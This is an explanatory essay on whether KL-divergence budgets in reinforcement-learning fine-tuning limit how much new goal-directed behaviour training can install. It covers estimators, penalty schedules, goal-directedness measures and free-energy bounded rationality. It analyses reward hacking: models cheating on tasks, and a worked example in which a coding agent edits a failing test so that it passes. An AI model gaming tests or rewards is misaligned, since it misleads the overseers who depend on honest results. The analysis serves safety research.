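# Does a KL budget limit how much new goal-directed behavior fine-tuning can install?

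## What a KL budget is and how fine-tuning uses one

A KL budget is a limit on how far training may move a language model's output probabilities from those of another model, usually the one training started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers mostly want such limits to prevent ordinary training problems. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists language drift (the model's prose gets worse), reward over-optimization (the model learns to score well without doing well) and the forgetting of earlier skills.

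A small enough KL budget might also be a safety guarantee of sorts, because if training can only move a model's outputs a little, perhaps it can only move the model's aims a little. This is appealing because KL is one of the few things about a training run that we can quantify. But the number depends on many choices, and it's hard to say what it limits without knowing them.

### Policies and training stages

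A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce a response, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action, here a piece of text, in a given situation. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy at two levels, the single token and the whole response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

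Language models are trained in stages. The first, pretraining, trains the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but bad at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then goes on to Jeb Bush, faith-based organizations and plant breeders' rights.

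Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer may be a second model trained to predict human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or a program that checks a maths answer or runs unit tests, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers use KL budgets mostly in the reinforcement learning stage. They measure the model's drift from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model from the start of that stage.

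### The divergence and its direction

For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the KL divergence on a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

KL divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. KL is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite if the trained policy can produce an output that has zero probability under the reference.

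Suppose a prompt has only two possible outcomes, comply or refuse. The reference model refuses 1% of the time, and the trained policy refuses half the time. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is ln(0.50/0.01) = 3.91 for refusal and ln(0.50/0.99) = −0.68 for compliance. The policy produces each outcome half the time, so the KL divergence is the average of the two, 1.61 nats or 2.3 bits.

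Swapping the two policies, so that the average runs over the reference's outputs, gives 0.64 nats for the same pair. KL lacks the formal properties of a distance, as Lambert notes in *Regularization*, although people do call it "KL distance". The penalty in fine-tuning normally puts the trained policy first, a version called reverse KL.

KL divergence can differ greatly depending on its direction. Suppose training reduces refusals from 1% to 0%. The trained-to-reference KL is only −ln(0.99), or 0.01 nats, because it averages over the trained policy's outputs, which include no refusals. The reference-to-trained KL is infinite. In general, removing outputs with total reference probability *q* and keeping the rest in proportion gives a trained-to-reference KL of −ln(1−*q*) nats, so removing outputs that made up half of the reference's probability gives only 0.69 nats. This KL is much larger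 when training makes the policy produce outputs that the reference finds improbable. For example, making a one-in-a-million response certain takes 13.8 nats.

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this asymmetry. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, until just before its score on a validation set began to fall. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference, with KL penalties of various strengths. After 100 steps, stronger penalties had drastically reduced the trained-to-reference KL, but the reference-to-trained KL fell much less and stayed large. Huang and colleagues read this as the policy collapsing onto a few shortcut solutions and dropping others that the reference knew. Penalties of ordinary strength only delayed the fall in validation score. A penalty strong enough to prevent the fall also stopped the model from improving.

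Supervised fine-tuning uses KL in the opposite direction. Lambert shows that minimizing the fine-tuning loss amounts to minimizing the KL from the training data to the model. This KL doesn't involve the starting model, so plain supervised fine-tuning has no KL budget.

### From tokens to whole episodes

Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the log ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens. This gives the chain rule for KL:

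$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{episode}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Whole-episode KL, the divergence over a complete response or interaction, is the expected sum of the per-token divergences. The expectation is over text written by the trained policy, so the sum covers only situations that policy reaches. Tool outputs add nothing to the sum, because the same environment produces them under either policy.

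A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 2,000-token response. For a single token, 0.01 nats is a small change, about the same as shifting a coin flip from 50–50 to 57–43. But at 20 nats, the trained policy's responses are, in geometric mean, about 485 million times as probable under that policy as under the reference. Agents can write far more than 2,000 tokens. *TMax* (2026), a recipe for training models to work at a command line, allows 65,536 tokens in a run, which would come to about 655 nats at the same rate if the model wrote all of them.

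A per-token average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. Twenty nats over 2,000 tokens could come from slightly restyling every sentence, or from changing four decisions by 5 nats each and leaving the other 1,996 tokens exactly as before. The difference matters for understanding what a model is aiming at.

### Penalties, caps, controllers and step limits

The commonest way to hold a policy near its reference is a penalty. Training maximizes

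$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts, where β is the price of a nat in units of reward. In token-level implementations, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty falls on each token while the reward usually comes only at the end of the response.

A KL penalty implies a budget, even though it doesn't fix the KL in advance. If reward runs from 0 to 1, a policy that beats the reference on the penalized objective cannot have a KL above 1/β nats, because past that point the penalty exceeds any possible gain in reward. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, quotes a β of 0.05 for the open-instruct codebase, which would allow 20 nats. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Huang and colleagues give a β of 0.001. That would allow 1,000 nats, or half a nat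 per token of a 2,000-token response, which is barely a constraint. Real implementations rescale rewards, so these figures are only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

A hard cap limits KL directly, so training maximizes reward subject to KL ≤ δ. Ma and colleagues treat the usual KL penalty as a stand-in for such a cap, and their training curves are consistent with that view. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a fixed penalty, KL leveled off early. With no constraint, reward rose for a while and then dropped suddenly as KL spiked.

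With a controller, developers choose a target KL and let software adjust β until the run reaches it. The first paper to apply RLHF to language models worked this way, and Lambert gives its rule:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\left(1 + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)\right)$$

The penalty coefficient β rises when KL is above its target and falls when KL is below it. β can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates, during which KL can overshoot the target. *PowerGenie* (2026), a paper on power converter design, describes an exponential version that keeps β between a floor and a ceiling. Once β reaches the ceiling, it can't rise any further to bring KL back down to the target. *FG-ExPO* (2026) has no KL target and ties β to accuracy, lowering it on batches of problems the model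 mostly fails and raising it on easy ones. The policy can then drift furthest on the prompts where it has most to learn.

A KL budget is different from the limit inside PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for this kind of training. PPO compares the new policy with the one that generated the current batch of responses, which is usually only a few updates old. Once a sampled token's probability has changed by more than about 20% relative to its old value, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a crude limit. Raising a token's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 triggers the clip even though hardly any probability has moved, while a much larger shift, from 99% to 80%, can fail to trigger it. PPO's predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy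 optimization), capped the divergence itself, but this was also divergence from the previous policy.

Limiting each step doesn't bound total drift. If a token's probability can rise by 20% per step, a one-in-a-million token can approach certainty in about 76 steps without breaking the limit, and *TMax* runs last 500 steps. However, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the step limit does make KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly.

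### What a reported figure depends on

When a developer reports that a model stayed within 10 nats, the change is modest if the figure is per episode, but the model is unrecognizable if it is per token. The figure is also an average over a set of prompts, usually the training prompts, so it doesn't reflect what the model does on other prompts.

The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, Lambert writes, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run. The baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the snapshot that generated the latest data, because those models train from scratch and have no starting model worth staying near. That KL figure doesn't measure total drift.

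Other runs start with an ordinary reference and periodically replace it with the current policy. At the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β (the tilted policy), each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. If each round's optimum becomes the next round's reference, these exponentials multiply. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives from this that repeated rounds at a fixed penalty reach the same policy as a single optimization against the first reference with a smaller penalty. Ten rounds at β = 0.05 match one round at 0.005, even though measured KL returns to zero at every reset. This equivalence assumes that each round reaches its ideal optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with the equivalent shrinking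 β and found that the resets performed better, so real runs don't match the algebra exactly.

The logged KL also depends on which estimator the training code uses. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the code samples some and estimates the KL from their token probabilities. Three formulas are common. If *r* is a sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model, then K1 is −ln *r*, K2 is half the square of ln *r*, and K3 is *r* − 1 − ln *r*. In the refusal example, K1 returns 3.91 for a refusal and −0.68 for compliance, while K3 returns 2.93 and 0.30. Both average to the true KL of 1.61, but K2 averages 3.94, which is more than twice the true value.

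An accurate KL estimate doesn't guarantee a correct gradient, the direction in which training pushes the policy. Shah and colleagues worked out the gradient for each setup. K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it should act like no penalty, whatever β a paper reports. Of the four β values they tried with K1 in the loss, training was unstable at two for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. K3 in the reward led to collapse.

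Training with K3 in the loss is stable, and it is very common because GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular PPO variant for reasoning models, uses it. Its gradient is also wrong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies it as the gradient of the KL in the other direction, from reference to trained. A GRPO paper can therefore write one divergence in its objective while its code follows the gradient of the other. In theory, the reference-to-trained gradient should protect the outputs that the reference would have given, but it didn't in the runs of Huang and colleagues, who also used K3. A likely reason is that the estimate uses only tokens that the trained policy samples, so it leaves out outputs that the policy has stopped producing.

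### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The KL penalty is still standard in RLHF, where the reward comes from a fallible model of human preferences. Lambert calls it the most popular form of regularization in implementations as of 2026. But it is disappearing from training with verifiable rewards and from agent training.

Several recent training runs omitted the KL term, and none of the reasons given here concerns a model's aims. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. *TMax* lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 and limits only divergence from the policy that generated the data. Lambert, who worked on TMax, reports that a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and maths problems, omitted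 the term because a second copy of the model didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs.

Some developers still use the KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it, with a corrected K3 estimator, and varies its strength by domain. It reports that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without a penalty easily collapsed, and that a β as small as 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. By the 1/β arithmetic, a penalty this small allows roughly 10,000 nats, which is probably too loose to have kept the policy close to its starting point. Presumably the penalty helped by steadying the updates.

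GLM-5 is also not entirely free of KL. Its last training stage is distillation, in which the model learns from earlier checkpoints of itself. The training signal is the log ratio between the checkpoint's probability and the model's own. This is equivalent to the K1 penalty, except that it pulls the model toward checkpoints that reinforcement learning has already changed.

A run without a KL penalty still has a KL from the base model. Lambert shows a log from OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which KL rises and then fluctuates over about a million episodes, and he calls this pattern healthy. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that KL grew gradually for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β = 0, the objective makes no reference to the base model. Such a run has no KL budget, so a theorem about budgets applies to it only through the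 KL it reached, if someone measured it.

The belief that a KL budget keeps fine-tuning from changing a model much bundles together three claims:

- A KL budget limits how much reward training can gain.
- A KL budget limits whether training can give the model a new objective.
- A KL budget limits behavior that stays hidden until a rare prompt sets it off.

Claims about reward, objectives, and behavior on rare prompts need separate arguments, because a proof about reward doesn't show what happens to objectives, and an average over ordinary prompts may contain very little information about rare ones.

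## Optimization power, new objectives and goal-directed behavior told apart

Fine-tuning can make a model better at hitting a target and can also change which target the model aims at. KL has an exact relation to how improbable a hit would be under the reference model, but no such relation to the model's aims, partly because it's hard to say what counts as an aim.

### Optimization power and its price in nats

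Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly something pushes the world toward outcomes it prefers. The measure needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and a distribution that gives each outcome's probability if no optimizer were at work. Take the outcome that happened, add up the probability of every outcome ranked at least as high, and convert the total to bits:

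$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)}$$

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), getting the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits of optimization, because a random draw would do at least that well a quarter of the time. Ten bits corresponds to an outcome that a random draw would match or beat one time in 1,024.

In fine-tuning, the natural distribution to use is the reference policy, and the bits then convert exactly into nats of KL. Let $E$ be a set of outputs with total probability $p$ under the reference, such as all responses that score above some threshold. Let $\pi_E$ be the reference restricted to $E$: it never produces anything outside $E$, and inside $E$ it keeps the reference's proportions, so each output has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/p$. The log ratio is then the same for every output it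 can produce, which makes the average easy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y \in E} \pi_E(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/p}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

No policy can guarantee an output in $E$ for less. If $\pi$ produces only outputs in $E$, its KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) + \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

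The KL from $\pi$ to $\pi_E$ can't be negative, so ln(1/*p*) is the minimum. Guaranteeing 10 bits of selection requires at least ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats of KL. A policy that lands in $E$ only sometimes can use less, and the KL for best-of-n selection (sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score) is slightly different.

This result applies to reaching a threshold, not to average optimization power. If outcomes vary continuously, a policy restricted to the top 1/1,024 of outcomes averages 11.4 bits of optimization power, because most of its outcomes exceed the threshold. A policy that puts extra weight on the very best outcomes can average 14.8 bits with the same KL divergence of 6.9 nats.

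The same arithmetic applies to effects in the world. If the environment responds to a given output in the same way under both policies, the KL between the two distributions over effects can't exceed the KL between the two distributions over outputs. So making a one-in-a-million effect certain takes at least as much KL as making a one-in-a-million response certain. But a policy can use a lot of KL without changing any effect that matters, for instance by writing everything in a different style.

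Neither number measures the stakes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Counted over all possible worlds, pressing the first button takes far more optimization power, although both are equally easy to press. If the reference policy presses each button half the time, a policy that always presses the same button has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from it, whichever button that is.

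The choice of reference matters even more, because Yudkowsky measures against a world with no optimizer in it, while fine-tuning starts from a trained model that already does many things that would be improbable in such a world. Suppose the reference writes a working program in half of its attempts. Training it to write one every time can take as little as one bit of KL, even though random typing would almost never produce one. A KL budget limits the optimization that fine-tuning adds to the reference, which may already have a great deal.

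### Goals as predictions

Something without a goal can produce an improbable result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, and Yudkowsky asks how we would know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answers that supposing a mind is worthwhile only when it improves our predictions by more than the complexity it adds. It isn't worthwhile for a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description than "it wants to land heads".

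MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a formula, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. For each average score that some policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. The resulting set, $\Pi_U$, represents agents that pursue the goal with every degree of competence. They then pick the member of the set that best predicts the observed behavior, and subtract the accuracy of a uniformly random guess:

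$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action in situation $s_t$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions.

The running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor also assigns 80% probability to that move, and its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

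MEG is closely related to KL. Adding and subtracting the policy's own log probability inside the formula gives

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$$

where $\pi'$ is now the best predictor. So MEG is the part of a policy's divergence from randomness that the goal explains. A fine-tuning budget concerns a different divergence, the one from the reference model, and the two can come apart completely. Suppose training turns the 80% mouse into one that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time. MEG is still 0.19, because it ignores whether a policy seeks an outcome or avoids it. The objective has reversed, at a KL of 0.83 nats.

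MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small gridworld with a cliff along one edge. As they mixed more random moves into an optimal policy, its MEG fell toward zero. MEG with respect to the task also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the goal region. The policies were still optimal, but success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system was aiming at it.

MEG is awkward to apply to a language model. With a flexible enough choice of utility function, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues don't think it would be very insightful to compute MEG over the text a model writes. It has to be measured over something the text brings about, such as passing tests or deleted files. They also point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and so end up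 in different parts of the environment. This is a problem for bounding goal-directedness with KL, because a difference at one decision may add less than a nat of KL.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each description gives a different goal to test. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so pursuing the black hole looks the same as wandering. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

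The score does seem to depend on the description. But we can test whether fine-tuning changed an objective without a single correct score, by finding situations where the old and new objectives would lead to different actions and checking which one better predicts what the trained model does. For example, offering the mouse bread would help show whether it wants cheese in particular or is just hungry. Without such situations, it's unclear what it means to say that the objective stayed the same.

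### Skills, tendencies and objectives

A change in behavior might also be a change in what the model can do, or a new habit. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual distinction between a capability, which is what a system can do, and a propensity, which is what it tends to do.

More capability normally helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore models success as likely when a propensity falls within a range whose width depends on the task. In one example, a system with a bias toward red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice. With $200 in the blue pot, a system with the same slight bias still chooses correctly. The wrong choice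 in the first case would therefore be poor evidence that the system had lost its preference for more money.

Separating willingness from skill takes more work. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. They estimate it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use of capabilities}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

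where each $R$ is an average score. They asked models to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements of each block, and worked out what full use of a model's abilities would achieve from how well it measured blocks as a separate task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, full effort would give 17 cm and the model's towers averaged 16 cm, the score would be 0.5. Most of the models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of 1. Often the models took too few measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. If fine-tuning made such a model build taller towers, the reward curve wouldn't show whether it had become better at measuring or just more willing to measure.

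A tendency can also look like a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through small mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. But the model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, so the key looks more like a distraction than a rival objective.

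Arghal and colleagues argue that behavior alone can't settle such questions, since a system with bad aims might behave well when doing so serves them. They therefore also trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations and used them to recover a rough map of the maze. KL has the same limitation as behavioral tests, because it depends only on output probabilities.

An objective can change behavior in more kinds of situations than a tendency can, and this is the difference that matters for a KL budget. A purchasing assistant that recommends one of two equally good suppliers might pick up a habit of naming supplier A more often. If it instead acquired the objective of getting supplier A more business, it might also hide a rival's discount or argue against competitive bidding. On prompts that only ask for a name, the habit and the objective can produce identical outputs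 and identical KL.

### Three worked cases

Suppose training ruins a model so badly that it picks every token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000. Suppose also that, at each step, the reference model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over 100 sensible tokens and the remaining 1% evenly over the rest. Nearly every token the ruined model picks is one of the rest, and each of those is about 100 times as probable under the ruined model as under the reference. The KL is therefore about 4.6 nats per token, or about 9,200 nats over 2,000 tokens. (A real reference model would soon assign gibberish more probability, which would lower the figure.) The ruined model's MEG is still zero for every goal, so a huge KL is a sign that the model has changed but isn't evidence that it has a new goal.

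Suppose an agent begins each task by writing down one of two destinations, A or B, with equal probability, and then plans a good route to it. Training makes it choose B every time but doesn't change how it plans routes. The choice of destination adds ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the reference model, which is the agent before training. Later decisions add nothing, because the reference model plans the same way once it has written down B. The total is therefore 0.69 nats regardless of the route's length.

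Now suppose the route to B takes 20 moves with two options each, and any wrong move makes the agent miss B. The trained agent's MEG with respect to reaching B is 20 × 0.69 = 13.9 nats, twenty times its KL from the reference. Nearly all of the improbable, goal-directed behavior was already available in the reference, so training only had to select it. A small KL budget therefore can't rule out a new objective in general, because the KL needed depends on how likely the reference already was to adopt that objective.

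**A persistent small bias.** Suppose the purchasing assistant makes 1,000 separate recommendations in one long episode. The reference picks supplier A half the time, and the trained policy picks it 60% of the time, independently on each occasion. Each decision costs

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

and 1,000 of them cost about 20 nats. A whole-episode cap of 5 nats would hold the bias to about 55%. So a cap does bind on a bias that the policy expresses many times in uncorrelated choices, even when each choice looks harmless.

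For small biases, each decision adds about twice the square of the shift in probability to the KL divergence. With a cap of $K$ nats and $n$ decisions, the largest shift is therefore about $\sqrt{K/2n}$, which shrinks as the episode gets longer. The total number of extra recommendations is $n$ times that, or about $\sqrt{Kn/2}$, so it grows with the length of the episode. At 20 nats, the policy can add about 100 recommendations for supplier A in 1,000 decisions and about 1,000 in 100,000. Both totals are 6.3 standard deviations above the reference policy's expected count, so anyone who counted the recommendations would notice the bias.

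This protection depends on the choices being independent and in the same episode. If they all followed from a single early decision to favor supplier A, the KL might come only from that decision, as it did for the planner. If each recommendation came in a separate conversation, the KL per episode would be only 0.02 nats, and a cap of 5 nats per episode would not limit them.

### The dispute over how much work KL does

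People on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, have drawn opposite conclusions about how KL limits affect an agent's plans. One argument starts with an old thought experiment in which someone asks a powerful optimizer to get their mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. According to this argument, game-playing systems of the 2010s often found perverse solutions like this, and language models do so less often, perhaps partly because of their training algorithms. Since TRPO, many of these algorithms have limited how much each update changes the probabilities of actions, and they reinforce actions the model has already tried successfully. A model trained this way should bring the mother out through the front door rather than use explosives, unless plans like blowing up the building have worked for it before.

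According to one reply to that argument, the KL penalty is much less effective because it mostly works at the level of sentences. On this view, it keeps the model from writing gibberish but has little effect on its long-term plans, so the model can still cheat blatantly on a task, in elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to the cheating.

A KL budget can keep bad plans rare only if they are rare under the reference model and the budget is smaller than the KL divergence needed to make them common. The budget must also apply to whole episodes and be measured against a fixed reference. The per-update limits in TRPO and PPO don't meet this condition. A separate limit is that training can only reward behavior the model tries. This is true even without a KL penalty, but it offers less protection in a long training run because every update changes what the model will try next.

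The skeptical view holds only if the reference gives the bad plan a reasonable chance at the few points where the model chooses a plan, and then carries it out much as the trained policy would. When both conditions hold, cheating takes as little KL as giving the planner a new destination. But KL over a whole episode includes the tokens that determine the plan as well as those that determine the wording. If the reference would carry out a plan in one episode per billion, making that plan certain requires a KL of at least 20.7 nats, however natural each sentence sounds.

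For example, suppose cheating earns 0.2 more reward than honest work, and training reaches the optimum under its KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the odds of cheating rise by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.05}$, or about 55. A model that cheated in one of every 1,000 episodes before training would then cheat in about 5% of them, and a model that cheated in one of every billion would cheat in about one of every 18 million. With a coefficient of 0.001, the factor is about $10^{87}$, and cheating becomes practically certain even for the second model, provided that training ever finds the cheat.

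So both sides can be right, about different plans and different penalties. To tell which side is right about a particular plan, we need to know how often the reference model would carry it out. If it would do so in one in a billion episodes, we would have to sample about a billion episodes to expect to see the plan once.

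## The free-energy theory of bounded rationality

The KL needed to install a plan depends on how often the reference model would have carried it out anyway. A branch of decision theory builds on much the same idea. It models a decision-maker who starts with habits and incurs a penalty, measured in KL, for departing from them. The formula for the best trade-off between reward and this penalty is identical to the optimum of KL-penalized fine-tuning. The theory also suggests an argument for KL budgets as a safety measure. If KL measures how much deliberation a decision takes, a model with a small budget shouldn't be able to pursue anything very deliberately.

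In classical decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, no matter how much effort it takes to find. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that has to flee a predator. The predator would probably eat the antelope before it could consider every possible escape route. Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when they have limited time and effort to spend on a decision.

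### The axioms and the free energy

Ortega and Braun describe a decision as a change from one probability distribution to another. Before deliberating, the agent would take each action with some prior probability. Deliberation moves probability toward better actions, and this uses up time, energy or some other resource. They assume three things about the cost of narrowing the options down to a subset:

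- The cost is a number that depends only on the subset's probability.
- Costs add up, so narrowing in two steps costs as much as narrowing all at once.
- Less probable subsets cost more.

These axioms determine the formula up to a constant. When an agent narrows its options in steps, the probabilities multiply and the costs add, and the logarithm is the only monotonic function that turns products into sums. The cost of narrowing down to a subset with prior probability *p* is therefore (1/λ) ln(1/*p*), where λ sets the conversion between nats and utility. ln(1/*p*) is also the minimum KL needed to guarantee an outcome with prior probability *p*. Ortega and Braun had earlier derived a logarithm from similar axioms about utility in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), assuming that an agent is more likely to choose what it finds more desirable.

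The physical analogy is a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction *p* of the box at constant temperature *T* takes *kT* ln(1/*p*) of work, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the space fixes one bit, which half the molecule is in. Turning a train to face north also fixes one bit but takes far more energy. The axioms determine the form of the cost function but not how much each nat adds to it.

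This argument depends mainly on additivity, which isn't obviously true of real effort. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) studies a broader family of cost functions, which only have to rise whenever probability becomes more concentrated relative to the prior. KL is the only additive member of this family, up to a constant factor. Under many of the others, an agent can save resources by splitting one decision into several smaller ones.

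An agent usually ends up with a new distribution over actions instead of a clean subset. Its cost is then the average log ratio of new to old probability, which is the KL from the prior. Subtracting this from expected utility gives the free-energy functional (physicists would flip the sign):

$$F[p] = \sum_x p(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior policy, $U$ is the utility function and λ is the inverse temperature. A higher λ reduces the penalty on deliberation. Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper uses β for the inverse temperature, but in fine-tuning β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence, which is 1/λ.

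### Deriving the tilted policy

Which policy maximizes $F$? The trick is to write the utility as a logarithm, $U(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln e^{\lambda U(x)}$, and combine the two sums:

$$F[p] = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)\,e^{\lambda U(x)}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms $p_0(x)e^{\lambda U(x)}$ don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total fixes that:

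$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\lambda U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\lambda U(x)}$$

Substituting $p^*$ back in gives

$$F[p] = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL in the second term can't be negative, and it is zero only when $p = p^*$. So the tilted policy $p^*$ is the unique optimum, and its free energy is (1/λ) ln *Z*. Any other policy falls short by its own KL from the tilted policy, divided by λ. (One corollary in the 2012 paper leaves the prior out of *Z*, but the paper's later equations include it.)

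### A three-action example

Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test. By habit it tries to fix the bug 70% of the time, reports that it can't in 29% of cases, and edits the test so that it passes in the remaining 1%. The scoring program gives an average of 0.6 for attempted fixes, because some don't work, 0 for giving up and 1 for editing the test. The tilted policies look like this:

| λ | Fix the bug | Give up | Edit the test | Average utility | KL from prior (nats) | Free energy |
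|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 1.7% | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 56% | 0.06% | 44% | 0.77 | 1.53 | 0.62 |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% | 1.00 | 4.61 | 0.95 |

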